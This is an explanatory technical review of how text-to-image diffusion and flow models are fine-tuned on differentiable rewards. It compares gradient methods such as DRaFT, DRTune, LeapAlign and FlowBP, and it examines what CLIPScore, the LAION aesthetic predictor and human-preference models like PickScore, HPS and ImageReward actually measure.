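Differentiating all 50 steps gives the exact gradient of the objective, yet it did worst of all the trained versions, probably because of the product of Jacobians. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's length grew sharply with $K$. They tried gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Strict clipping helped the 50-step version a lot and made no difference to the one-step version, but the 50-step version still did worse.

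The measured angles between gradients suggest why. For $K$ above 30, the gradient was almost at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone. The long sum contains the last step's term unchanged, so the other terms combined must have been much larger. Clipping shrinks the whole sum without changing the proportions of its terms. A very large gradient also tends to be valid only for tiny changes to the weights, so even an exact gradient can be a poor guide for a step of practical size.

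Training on the last step changes more than the fine details because all steps share the same weights, so what the generator learns from that step carries over to earlier ones. Clark and colleagues switched the LoRA weights on for only part of the rollout and found that they had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the picture substantially.

### Reaching the early steps

This carry-over is limited because the early steps largely determine a picture's layout, and a gradient from the last step contains little information about how to change it. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using a reward for mirror symmetry. They measured asymmetry as the difference between a picture and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the picture's pixel values so that a plain grey picture wouldn't score well. They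 trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method for two hours on four A100 GPUs. Every earlier method ended with an asymmetry of 0.72 or more, including a version of DRaFT that differentiated through the last 10 steps. Their own method, DRTune, reduced it to 0.055.

DRTune places the stop-gradient on the network's input at every step:

$$z_{i-1} = z_i - h_i\, v_\theta\big(\mathrm{sg}(z_i)\big),$$

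where $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient. The gradient still flows along the direct path from $z_i$ to $z_{i-1}$, so early steps receive it, but it no longer passes through the network on the way. Every $M_i$ becomes the identity matrix, and nothing can explode. (In older diffusion samplers it becomes a plain number.) In the toy sampler, the two steps contribute $-0.75$ and $-0.5$, for a total of $-1.25$. The missing $-0.25$ is the effect that the first step has on the last step's velocity.

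The stop-gradient also makes the terms independent of each other, so the program can skip any of them to save memory. DRTune trains a few evenly spaced steps per rollout, ideally about a tenth of the total. Like ReFL, it ends the rollout at a random late step and scores a one-step estimate of the clean image.

Wu and colleagues found that without the stop-gradient, the gradient's norm rose steeply when they trained about 15 steps or more. They also added the stop-gradient to AlignProp (Prabhudesai et al., 2023), which trains about half the steps on average, chosen at random with a bias towards late ones. AlignProp then needed roughly half as many iterations to reach a similar reward.

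Early steps mattered much less for rewards that depend less on layout. On HPS v2.1, with scores multiplied by 100, DRTune reached 40.6, ReFL 39.4, DRaFT-LV 39.0 and AlignProp 34.0. AlignProp was unstable, and it was also slow, so it completed fewer updates in the two hours. Wu and colleagues then used DRTune on SDXL, and people preferred the result to the original SDXL in 69 percent of comparisons. They preferred it to Midjourney v5.2, a commercial generator of the time, in 37 percent.

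LeapAlign, the 2026 method of Liang and colleagues, restores part of what DRTune throws away. It first runs the whole sampler without recording. Then it picks two random points on the rollout, a noisier latent $z_k$ and a cleaner one $z_j$, and leaps from $z_k$ to $z_j$ with a single velocity:

$$\hat z_j = z_k - (t_k - t_j)\,v_\theta(z_k).$$

The leap's estimate $\hat z_j$ differs from the real latent $z_j$, so LeapAlign adds the difference as a constant, $\hat z_j + \mathrm{sg}(z_j - \hat z_j)$. The sum equals $z_j$, but its gradient flows only through the leap. A second leap goes from $z_j$ to the finished latent in the same way. Memory use doesn't grow with the length of the rollout because the backward pass contains only two network calls.

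Two calls to the network produce one gradient term that passes through the network's input, which Liang and colleagues call the nested gradient. They keep this term but multiply it by 0.3 when training on HPS v2.1. If the two leaps match the toy sampler's two steps, the gradient is $-1.25 - 0.3 \times 0.25 = -1.325$, which lies between DRTune's value and the exact one.

Removing the nested gradient lowered LeapAlign's HPS v2.1 score on FLUX.1-dev only slightly, from 0.409 to 0.406, still well above DRTune's 0.388. Most of the lead over DRTune must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the leaps themselves and scoring the finished picture. Liang and colleagues also give more weight to rollouts whose leaps land close to the real latents, which raised the score too.

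SRPO (Shen et al., 2025) also trains across the whole rollout, but it matters more as a remedy for reward hacking.

### Four choices behind every method

Wang and colleagues noticed that all these methods replace the true backward pass with a shorter one. Their framework, FlowBP, defines the replacement by four choices: which picture the reward scores, which steps carry a gradient, how much each of those steps counts, and whether any gradient passes from one step to another through the network. The table below sorts the methods by three of these choices.

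| Method | Input to the reward | Steps with a gradient | Gradient through the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | Finished sample | All | Full product |
| DRaFT-K | Finished sample | Last K | Up to K−1 factors |
| AlignProp | Finished sample | Random, mostly late | Long product |
| ReFL | One-step clean estimate | One random late step | None |
| DRaFT-LV | Finished sample and noisy copies, cleaned in one step | Last | None |
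| DRTune | One-step clean estimate from a late step | A few, evenly spaced | None |
| LeapAlign | Finished sample | Two, at random | One factor, scaled down |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Finished sample | Three or four | None |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Finished sample | Three to five | One factor, usually scaled down |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Finished sample | Several in each of two leaps | One factor, scaled down |

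Finally, the methods differ in how much of the rollout each velocity covers. A single velocity covers all the remaining time in ReFL, a whole leap in LeapAlign, and only its own Euler step in FlowBP-Sparse and FlowBP-Bridge.

FlowBP-Sparse is the simplest of the three new methods. It runs the sampler without recording and saves every latent and velocity. It then recomputes a few velocities at the saved latents, this time with recording on, and adds up all the Euler steps again. The recomputed velocities have the same values as the saved ones, so the sum ends exactly at the finished latent. Its gradient is

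$$-\sum_{i \in A} h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_i)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $A$ is the set of recomputed steps. FlowBP-Bridge splits the rollout in two and lets some gradient pass across the split through the network. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps but fits a curve through several velocities in each, which makes the leaps more accurate.

The leap's accuracy matters because LeapAlign computes the reward's gradient at the finished picture but passes it back through a leap that would have ended at a different point. Wang and colleagues plotted the gap between the two during training and found that its spikes coincided with collapses in the reward. They saw smaller gaps with FlowBP-Lagrange.

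### Finished pictures and estimates

Preference models learn from finished pictures, so their scores for the blurry one-step estimates from early steps may be unreliable. Training may also improve these estimates, which users never see, instead of the finished picture. For example, a generator could raise its score by making its estimates sharper or more colourful. ReFL and DRTune limit the problem by taking their estimates from late steps, where little noise remains.

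Wang and colleagues tested how much harm still comes from scoring an estimate instead of the finished sample. They changed ReFL and DRTune on FLUX.1-dev so that the reward scored the finished sample, and kept the trained steps the same. ReFL's HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993, and DRTune's rose from 0.3920 to 0.4004. Four other scores not used in training also rose. The gains are small but consistent, and Liang and colleagues likewise got worse results when LeapAlign's reward scored estimates instead of finished samples.

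Wang and colleagues also classify DRaFT-LV as scoring an estimate, whereas Clark and colleagues describe their reward as scoring the final image. Both descriptions fit because the one-step clean estimate from the last noisy latent, $z_1 - t_1 v_\theta(z_1)$, is the same calculation as the sampler's last Euler step. Only the noisy copies differ from what the sampler produces, and they contain so little noise that the difference should be slight. DOODL and ReNO also score final images.

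### The methods compared on newer generators

Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods on three flow-matching models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base. They trained every method using HPS v2.1 as the reward, for 250 iterations on SD3.5-M and 300 on the FLUX models. The held-out rewards included PickScore. They ran GenEval only on FLUX.1-dev.

| Method | SD3.5-M: HPS v2.1 / PickScore | FLUX.1-dev: HPS v2.1 / PickScore | FLUX.2-Klein: HPS v2.1 / PickScore | FLUX.1-dev: GenEval |
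|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 / 22.50 | 0.302 / 22.59 | 0.287 / 22.32 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 0.387 / 23.40 | 0.393 / 23.69 | 0.427 / 23.60 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 / 23.35 | 0.390 / 23.63 | 0.423 / 23.63 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | 0.387 / 23.29 | 0.392 / 23.67 | 0.412 / 23.57 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 / 23.31 | 0.406 / 23.62 | 0.425 / 23.49 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 / 23.41 | 0.408 / 23.75 | 0.438 / 23.84 | 68.2 |
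| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 / 23.41 | 0.412 / 23.80 | 0.439 / 23.77 | 68.8 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 / 23.50 | 0.413 / 23.78 | 0.432 / 23.69 | 69.9 |

The FlowBP methods score highest on both rewards on all three models, but the best one varies. The choice of method matters much less than whether the model is trained on the reward at all. On FLUX.1-dev, every method raised HPS v2.1 by at least 0.088, and the best and worst differed by only 0.023.

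A higher score on the reward used in training also didn't always bring higher scores on held-out rewards. Among the four older methods on FLUX.1-dev, LeapAlign had the highest score on HPS v2.1, the training reward, but the lowest on PickScore, which was held out. On ImageReward, also held out, it scored best of the four on all three models. These scores come from models trained on human choices, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a user study.

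The GenEval column doesn't support the view that early steps are essential to layout. DRaFT-LV trains only the last step, yet it scored higher than DRTune and LeapAlign, which both reach early steps. These gaps may be due to chance, which can move the score by about a point because GenEval uses only about 2,200 pictures per model. FlowBP-Sparse and FlowBP-Bridge also favour late steps when choosing which velocities to recompute. With their settings for FLUX.1-dev, a single draw falls among the last 12 of 25 steps about 96 percent of the time.

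Liang and colleagues had found the opposite on GenEval, where LeapAlign did better when it drew its two points from the whole rollout than when it used only the later half. In their experiments it also gained 8.9 points over the original FLUX.1-dev, against 4.2 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. The training prompts are one likely reason. Liang and colleagues trained on 50,000 prompts made with GenEval's own scripts, many of them about positions and counts, while Wang and colleagues used general prompts. Training the early steps may help mainly when the prompts and the reward provide a training signal about layout, as the symmetry reward did.

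The results also depend on who implements a method. DRaFT-LV has no official code, so Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each wrote their own. On SD3.5-M, Liang and colleagues' version reached 0.351 on HPS v2.1 after 200 iterations, and Wang and colleagues' version reached 0.382 after 250. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the trained methods on this model in the table above.

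## What do CLIP similarity and aesthetic scores measure?

The gradient can only improve what the reward measures, regardless of how it reaches the generator. CLIP similarity and the LAION aesthetic predictor are two of the earliest rewards still in use. CLIP similarity measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate a picture from 1 to 10, and it doesn't use the prompt. The only information either reward uses about the picture is the vector that CLIP's image encoder outputs.

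### CLIP similarity as a score

The usual form of CLIP similarity is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced for grading image captions. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $t$,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(v,t) = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(v,t),\,0\big).$$

The CLIPScore paper reports no negative cosines and most values between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying the cosine by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. In a reward, this factor only makes the gradient 2.5 times larger. The cut-off at zero would remove the gradient for negative cosines, but this hardly matters if none occur.

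CLIPScore is good at detecting gross mismatches between pictures and captions. Hessel and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which people had compared pairs of captions for the same picture. When one caption was right and the other was wrong, CLIPScore matched the majority's choice 99.3 percent of the time. When both were correct and written by people, the figure fell to 56.5 percent, where guessing gives 50. These choices were hard to predict, since no other metric in the comparison got above 65.4 percent. In another test, one noun in a correct caption was replaced with a wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", and CLIPScore rated the correct caption higher 87.2 percent of the time.

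This pattern makes sense given how CLIP was trained. In each training step, it had to match a picture to its own caption among 32,767 others. If the caption is "three dogs playing on a beach", hardly any of the others will mention both dogs and a beach. The nouns are enough to identify the caption, so CLIP gains very little from encoding the number of dogs or the order of the words.

### Word order and attribute binding

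Suppose CLIP's text vector were just the sum of one vector per word. "An orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle" would then have the same text vector. A generator given the first prompt would get just as high a reward for drawing the second picture, and the reward gradient would never push it to swap the colours.

CLIP's text encoder captures more than which words a caption contains, but the cosine similarity between caption and image comes close to ignoring word order. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of two objects, each paired with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP picked the correct caption 50 to 58 percent of the time across datasets. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark with ordinary photos, it scored 80 percent when the wrong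 caption replaced part of the correct one, but 62 percent when it swapped two parts.

These tests compare different captions for the same picture, while a reward compares different pictures for the same caption. Winoground tests both, since each item has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-type models do only slightly better than chance on Winoground.

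CLIP's image and text vectors both contain information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the colour of a given object from a CLIP vector. With eight possible colours, the classifiers were right 96 percent of the time on image vectors and 100 percent on text vectors. But the two encoders store this information along different directions, so it contributes little to the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

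To fix this, they multiply the text vector by a learned matrix $A$ and leave both encoders unchanged. This raised accuracy from 58 to 95 percent on simple geometric shapes and from 62 to 74 percent on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, but made recognition of single objects slightly worse.

A developer could use $\cos(v, At)$ as a reward with almost no extra computation, because the text vector stays constant for each prompt. The experiments only tested matching, so we don't know whether this reward would train a generator to put colours on the right objects. The generator might raise the corrected score in other ways.

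### Counting

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) suggests that CLIP counts poorly because the nouns in a caption are usually enough to match it to its image without the number, and because captions rarely give exact numbers for larger groups. Automatically filtering 400 million web images for those whose captions gave the number of objects shown left more than 158,000 images with two of something, but only about 100 with ten.

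The same work introduced CountBench, a test with 540 pictures of two to ten objects. *CountCLIP* (2024) reports that the small CLIP model ViT-B/32 gets the number right 27.5 percent of the time. Guessing among the nine numbers would be right 11 percent of the time. CLIP similarity therefore contains some information about numbers, but much too little to enforce a prompt like "seven apples".

CLIP can also confuse a written number with a count. For the query "nine hearts", it retrieved a picture that contained the digit 9 and eleven hearts.

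### Writing the prompt into the picture

Text in an image can override the image's other content when CLIP classifies it. For example, CLIP may classify an object with a handwritten label as whatever the label says. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text in photos reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average.

When CLIP similarity is the reward, a generator can raise its score by writing the prompt into the picture. *TikZero* (2025) documents this effect in systems that produce scientific drawings from captions. One system had a higher CLIPScore than the others and also copied more of the caption into its drawings. When the researchers blanked out the text and scored the drawings again, the advantage disappeared. That system had not been trained to maximise CLIPScore, and such training would presumably make the copying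 worse.

*Dyslexify* (2025) traces the weakness to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass written text on to the final vector. Switching off these heads improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22 percent and reduced it on ordinary pictures by less than 1 percent. A reward built on this version of CLIP should give much less credit for writing the prompt's words in the image, but it would also be a poor reward for prompts that ask for lettering, such as a shop sign with a given name.

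### Detail that CLIP never receives

Shrinking a picture to CLIP's input size loses more detail the larger the original is. For a 1024 by 1024 image, each pixel CLIP receives covers about 21 original pixels. The CLIP model used in CLIPScore divides its input into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and a face 100 pixels wide in the original shrinks to 22 pixels, less than the width of one patch.

CLIP also does worse on crowded pictures. Koishigarina and colleagues used classifiers to predict an object's colour from CLIP's image vector. Accuracy was about 90 percent with two objects in the scene and around 60 percent with many. The researchers suggest that the encoder has trouble representing objects separately. Low resolution may also contribute, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

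### CLIP similarity as a training target

Clark and colleagues briefly tried CLIP similarity as the reward for DRaFT, with the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The score went up, but image quality degraded after many training steps. This is unsurprising, because CLIP's training doesn't favour a good picture of a raccoon over a bad one if the caption fits both.

For the same prompt, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 made a faithful picture less than half the time. After training on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, it almost always did. PickScore and HPSv2 also compare CLIP vectors, but they use CLIP models fine-tuned on human choices, so CLIP features can support a better reward than the original CLIP's cosine similarity.

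### The LAION aesthetic predictor

LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets of images and captions. In 2022 its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained a small model to pick attractive pictures out of billions. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) explains that the model predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed where the ratings came from:

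| Source | Pictures | Who rated them | Mean ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 210.1 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.48 |

Most of the AI-generated and logo pictures have a rating from only one person. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures. The photographs have far more ratings each, but these came from contest members who judged how good a photo was for a theme, such as skyscapes, so their votes can be compared only within a theme. Photos in contests about unpleasant emotions like fear also tended to get lower votes. The predictor is trained on all these ratings as if they were answers to Schuhmann's question.

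The predictor itself is a linear function on top of CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model. Schuhmann also tried more complex networks. Some had slightly lower prediction errors, but he preferred the linear model because its rankings looked best to him. With $v$ for the image vector scaled to length 1, the score is

$$s(v) = a\cdot v + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned. The prompt doesn't appear in this formula. If the prompt asks for a goat and the generator draws a handsome cat, the cat gets its full score.

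The formula also implies that the score's gradient with respect to $v$ is $a$ for every picture and every prompt. The highest-scoring vector of length 1 points in the same direction as $a$, so the predictor has a single ideal image vector. With CLIP similarity, the ideal is the prompt's own text vector, so it changes with the prompt. A generator may not be able to produce an image with exactly the predictor's ideal vector, but training pushes the goat, the frog and the butterfly all towards it.

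The aesthetic predictor tends to give realistic pictures higher scores. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39 percent of the collection but 73 percent of the works that scored 6.5 or more. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, 208 reached 6.5. Only one of 762 Picassos and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. About 60 percent of the training pictures are photographs, which may explain the preference for realism. The scores also differ with the people a caption mentions. The predictor therefore measures something narrower than beauty, and raising its score probably conflicts with following a prompt for a cubist portrait.

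### Maximising the aesthetic score

In 2023, the aesthetic predictor was the main reward used to test new training methods, usually with the same 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 pictures. Clark and colleagues got the DDPO figures directly from its developers because the published ones came from faulty code. DRaFT's 200-fold speed advantage was measured with this reward, and training on it also made DRaFT's pictures collapse into near-copies of one image.

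Clark and colleagues tried two fixes. One was dropout in the predictor, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the generator can't rely on any particular flaw. The pictures still collapsed, even with 95 percent switched off. The linear formula suggests why. Dropout normally scales up the remaining values to compensate, here by a factor of 20, so the average gradient stays the same. Each step becomes noisier, but training still moves toward the same ideal vector.

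The other fix they tried was a bonus for differences between pictures in the same training batch. To save computation, they compared each picture with only one other, by pairing the batch with a reversed copy of itself. They measured the difference either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Neither version was satisfactory. A large LPIPS bonus made the pictures more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make them look overly stylised.

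The supplement to *PRDP* shows what happens to other scores when training pursues this one. PRDP is a training method that uses only the value of the reward, like DDPO, but adds a penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the original generator. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score with the 45 animal prompts, then also measured HPSv2 and PickScore, which both take the prompt into account:

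| Model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

Both models with aesthetic scores above 9 did worse than the original model on HPSv2 and PickScore. They had also stopped following the prompt and made similar pictures for every animal. The drops in HPSv2 and PickScore are numerically small but large for these scales. If PickScore multiplies its cosines by 100, as CLIP can, a fall from 0.2155 to 0.1989 corresponds to a prediction that people would prefer the original model's picture about 84 percent of the time. With the strongest penalty, the aesthetic score still rose by almost 2 points, and neither HPSv2 nor PickScore fell.

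Scores above 9 should have raised suspicion anyway. Of the 2.37 billion LAION pictures with English captions, only 625,000, or about one in 3,800, score 6.5 or more. Even the median Cortès painting scores 7.09. A generated frog's score of 9.5 is far above the scores of nearly all real pictures, so the predictor is extrapolating.

### Where the two scores are still in use

CLIPScore is still a common way to evaluate captions when no human-written reference is available. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among its metrics for descriptions of traffic scenes, and *TikZero* (2025) uses it to compare generated drawings with their captions. CLIPScore is also combined with other rewards for image generators, as in the four-part reward of ReNO, a 2024 noise-optimisation method.

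Researchers still use the aesthetic predictor as a test reward for noise optimisation. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) used it with the same animal prompts and a one-step version of FLUX, a much stronger generator. When the noise could change freely, maximising the aesthetic score still made HPSv2 and ImageReward fall steadily and gave the pictures cartoon-like artifacts.

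The aesthetic predictor's larger role is probably in choosing training data. Stable Diffusion's first version learned from LAION pictures with a predicted score of 5 or more, and researchers still fine-tune generators on the subset above 6.5. Companies have also used the predictor to filter their internal datasets. Many researchers use it to evaluate finished generators too, though it may favour models whose training pictures it selected. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

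## What do PickScore, HPS and ImageReward learn from human choices?

PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are preference models built by fine-tuning networks that already connected pictures with text. Their training sets range from 137,000 to 798,000 human choices between pictures. A later model, MPS (the Multi-dimensional Preference Score), gives separate scores for beauty, detail and match to the prompt. What these models learn depends on who made the choices, which pictures they compared and what they were looking for.

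### Who chose, and between which pictures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited raters for *ImageReward* through a data annotation company. The prompts and pictures came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people had given Stable Diffusion and the pictures it made. A rater saw four to nine pictures for a prompt and scored each one from 1 to 7 for match to the text, fidelity and overall quality. The rater then ranked the pictures from best to worst.

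The written instructions defined fidelity with examples, such as Spider-Man having two legs and a unicorn having one horn. Pictures also had to be harmless, which ruled out violence and anything that caused "psychological discomfort". When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually mattered more than matching the prompt. A well-drawn picture that left out part of the prompt could therefore rank above one that included everything but had a deformed hand.

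*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) gave its raters no such criteria. People typed their own prompts into a web app, which showed them two pictures. The user picked one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one until the user changed the prompt. PickScore's training set contains 583,747 of these comparisons, made by 4,375 users. The users knew what they wanted, which a hired rater can only guess from the prompt, but the data doesn't record the reasons for their choices. Researchers still train on the second version of this dataset, which has 851,293 pairs according to *FestDPO* (2026).

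Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) introduced HPS v2 in *Human Preference Score v2*. Their annotators ranked pictures that different generators had made for the same prompt. Nearly all the generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2. The dataset also includes about 28,000 real photographs. The developers released version 2.1 in early 2024 and describe its training data only as "higher quality".

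The largest of these datasets belongs to MPS. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, had three annotators judge every pair, scoring each picture from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail quality, match to the prompt and overall impression. Aesthetics included composition, light and colour, while detail quality covered texture, blur and distorted faces or hands. About a third of the pictures came from KOLORS, an in-house generator at the Chinese company Kuaishou.

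| Model | Starting network | Raters | Comparisons | Main generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | Trained annotators, one per prompt | 136,892 | Stable Diffusion |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | App users, on their own prompts | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, SDXL variants |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | Annotators | about 798,000 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2 |
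| MPS | CLIP-H | 170 annotators, three per pair | 918,315 | KOLORS, Openjourney, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 |

### From choices to a score

PickScore has the same structure as CLIP. For a prompt $c$ and a picture $x$, the score is

$$s(x,c) = T\; E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x),$$

where the two encoders output vectors of length 1 and $T$ is CLIP's learned scaling factor. The score is therefore a scaled cosine similarity. For two pictures, a softmax turns the scores into a predicted preference:

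$$\hat p_1 = \frac{e^{s(x_1,c)}}{e^{s(x_1,c)}+e^{s(x_2,c)}} .$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{s(x_1,c)}$ gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

Kirstain and colleagues don't give a value for $T$, but published PickScores are usually around 22, which fits a cosine of about 0.22 and a factor of about 100, the most that CLIP allows. If two pictures score 22.6 and 23.8, the difference is 1.2, and $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is 0.77, so the model predicts a 77 percent preference for the second. Some software leaves out the factor and reports 0.226 and 0.238. Putting those numbers into the formula would wrongly give 50.3 percent.

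These scores are close to the FLUX.1-dev averages in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where FlowBP-Bridge raised PickScore from 22.59 to 23.80. If the gain were the same for every prompt, PickScore would predict that people prefer the trained model's picture 77 percent of the time. This is only a prediction about pictures from a generator that did not exist when the app's users made their choices.

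The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the user's choice and the prediction. The choice is encoded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a tie as (0.5, 0.5). In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the user chose the picture that scored 23.8 and 1.46 if the user chose the other one. A tie gives a loss of 0.17 and pulls the two scores together. Because a tie counts as half a win for each picture, the 77 percent is the chance that the second picture wins plus half the chance of a tie.

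ImageReward's loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x_w$ the better picture and $x_l$ the worse one. For pairs without ties, this is the same as PickScore's loss, but the network is different. ImageReward uses BLIP, another model trained on pictures and captions, and combines its image and text features through cross-attention, a layer that lets individual words draw on individual parts of the picture. A small network then outputs the score. With the same data, the BLIP version was right 65.1 percent of the time and a CLIP version 63.0 percent. Xu and colleagues had to freeze 70 percent of the transformer layers because the model overfitted quickly. ImageReward's scores have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, so a picture that scores one standard deviation higher than another has a predicted 73 percent chance of being preferred.

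HPS scores are cosines, which some researchers multiply by 100. On version 2, the average scores of 22 generators range from 0.236 for GLIDE to 0.279 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. On version 2.1, the same generators' averages run from 0.145 to 0.313, a range almost four times as wide. A reward weight that works for version 2 will probably be too large for version 2.1, because the gradient is likely to be larger too. Dreamlike Photoreal also fell from first place to fifth. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two versions or across different prompts.

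Reward training can raise a generator's score well above the benchmark's range. After training with DRaFT-LV, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.075 higher on HPS v2 than the best generator in the benchmark, while the best and worst are only 0.043 apart.

### How often the scores agree with people

The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the picture that people preferred gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50 percent. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tested the four models on four datasets, alongside two newer scorers built on vision-language models, UnifiedReward and HPSv3:

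| Model | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| HPS v2 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| MPS | 66.4 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.8 | 83.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |

HPS v2 was trained on HPD v2 and HPSv3 on HPDv3, so each model has an advantage in the column for its own dataset. GenAI-Bench, which consists of votes from a public comparison site, is a fairer test. On it, PickScore beats HPS v2 and MPS and comes within a point of HPSv3. This may be because PickScore's training data also comes from people who were choosing for themselves.

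The ranking of the older models depends heavily on whose choices they have to predict. On Xu and colleagues' test, ImageReward scored 65.1 percent and PickScore 62.8 percent. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, PickScore scored 70.5 percent and ImageReward 61.1 percent. Each model did better on its own developers' data, which suggests that the two learned somewhat different preferences, as expected from the different instructions.

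An accuracy of 70 percent is close to the rate at which people agree with one another. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs and found that two annotators chose the same picture 65.3 percent of the time, and two researchers 71.2 percent. On HPD v2, a single person matched the other raters' choices 78.1 percent of the time, less often than every model in the table except ImageReward. A model can match the raters more often than an individual does because it learns from many people, whose quirks partly cancel out.

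The rate at which raters agree isn't enough to determine how accurate a model could be. If raters choose independently and each has a chance $p$ of choosing the first picture, two raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If every pair were equally controversial, an agreement of 65.3 percent would mean that the more popular picture gets about 78 percent of the votes. A model that always picked the more popular picture would then match a rater's choice about 78 percent of the time. But the same agreement could arise if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, in which case that model would match only 65.3 percent of the time. ImageReward and HPS v2 both score about 65 percent on data from these annotators, so they could be close to the highest possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

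Kirstain et al. also asked friends and colleagues, whom they call experts, to predict the app users' choices. The experts' accuracy was 68.0 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for PickScore. Both scores include half points for ties, and random guessing scored 56.8 percent, so they can't be compared directly with the scores in the table. The experts didn't know what the users had in mind when writing their prompts.

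Accuracy is measured on existing pictures, while reward training uses the gradient to make new ones. Xu and colleagues tried both uses with Stable Diffusion 1.4. First, they generated 64 pictures per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Then they fine-tuned the generator with ReFL. Human raters compared the results with the original model's pictures:

| Reward | Best of 64 pictures | Fine-tuning with ReFL |
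|---|---|---|
| HPS, version 1 | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| ImageReward | 73.3% | 58.4% |

The rewards rank in the same order both times, but the gains from fine-tuning are much smaller. ReFL is an early method, so a newer one might have narrowed the gap. ImageReward may also have benefited from raters who applied the same criteria used to label its training data.

### Pictures from older generators

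Most of the pictures used to train these models come from generators released in 2022 and 2023, when bad anatomy was common. Annotators for ImageReward marked body problems, such as extra or missing limbs, in about 21 percent of pictures on average across prompt categories. A reward model can predict many choices between such pictures by detecting obvious failures, but this helps less when both pictures are anatomically sound.

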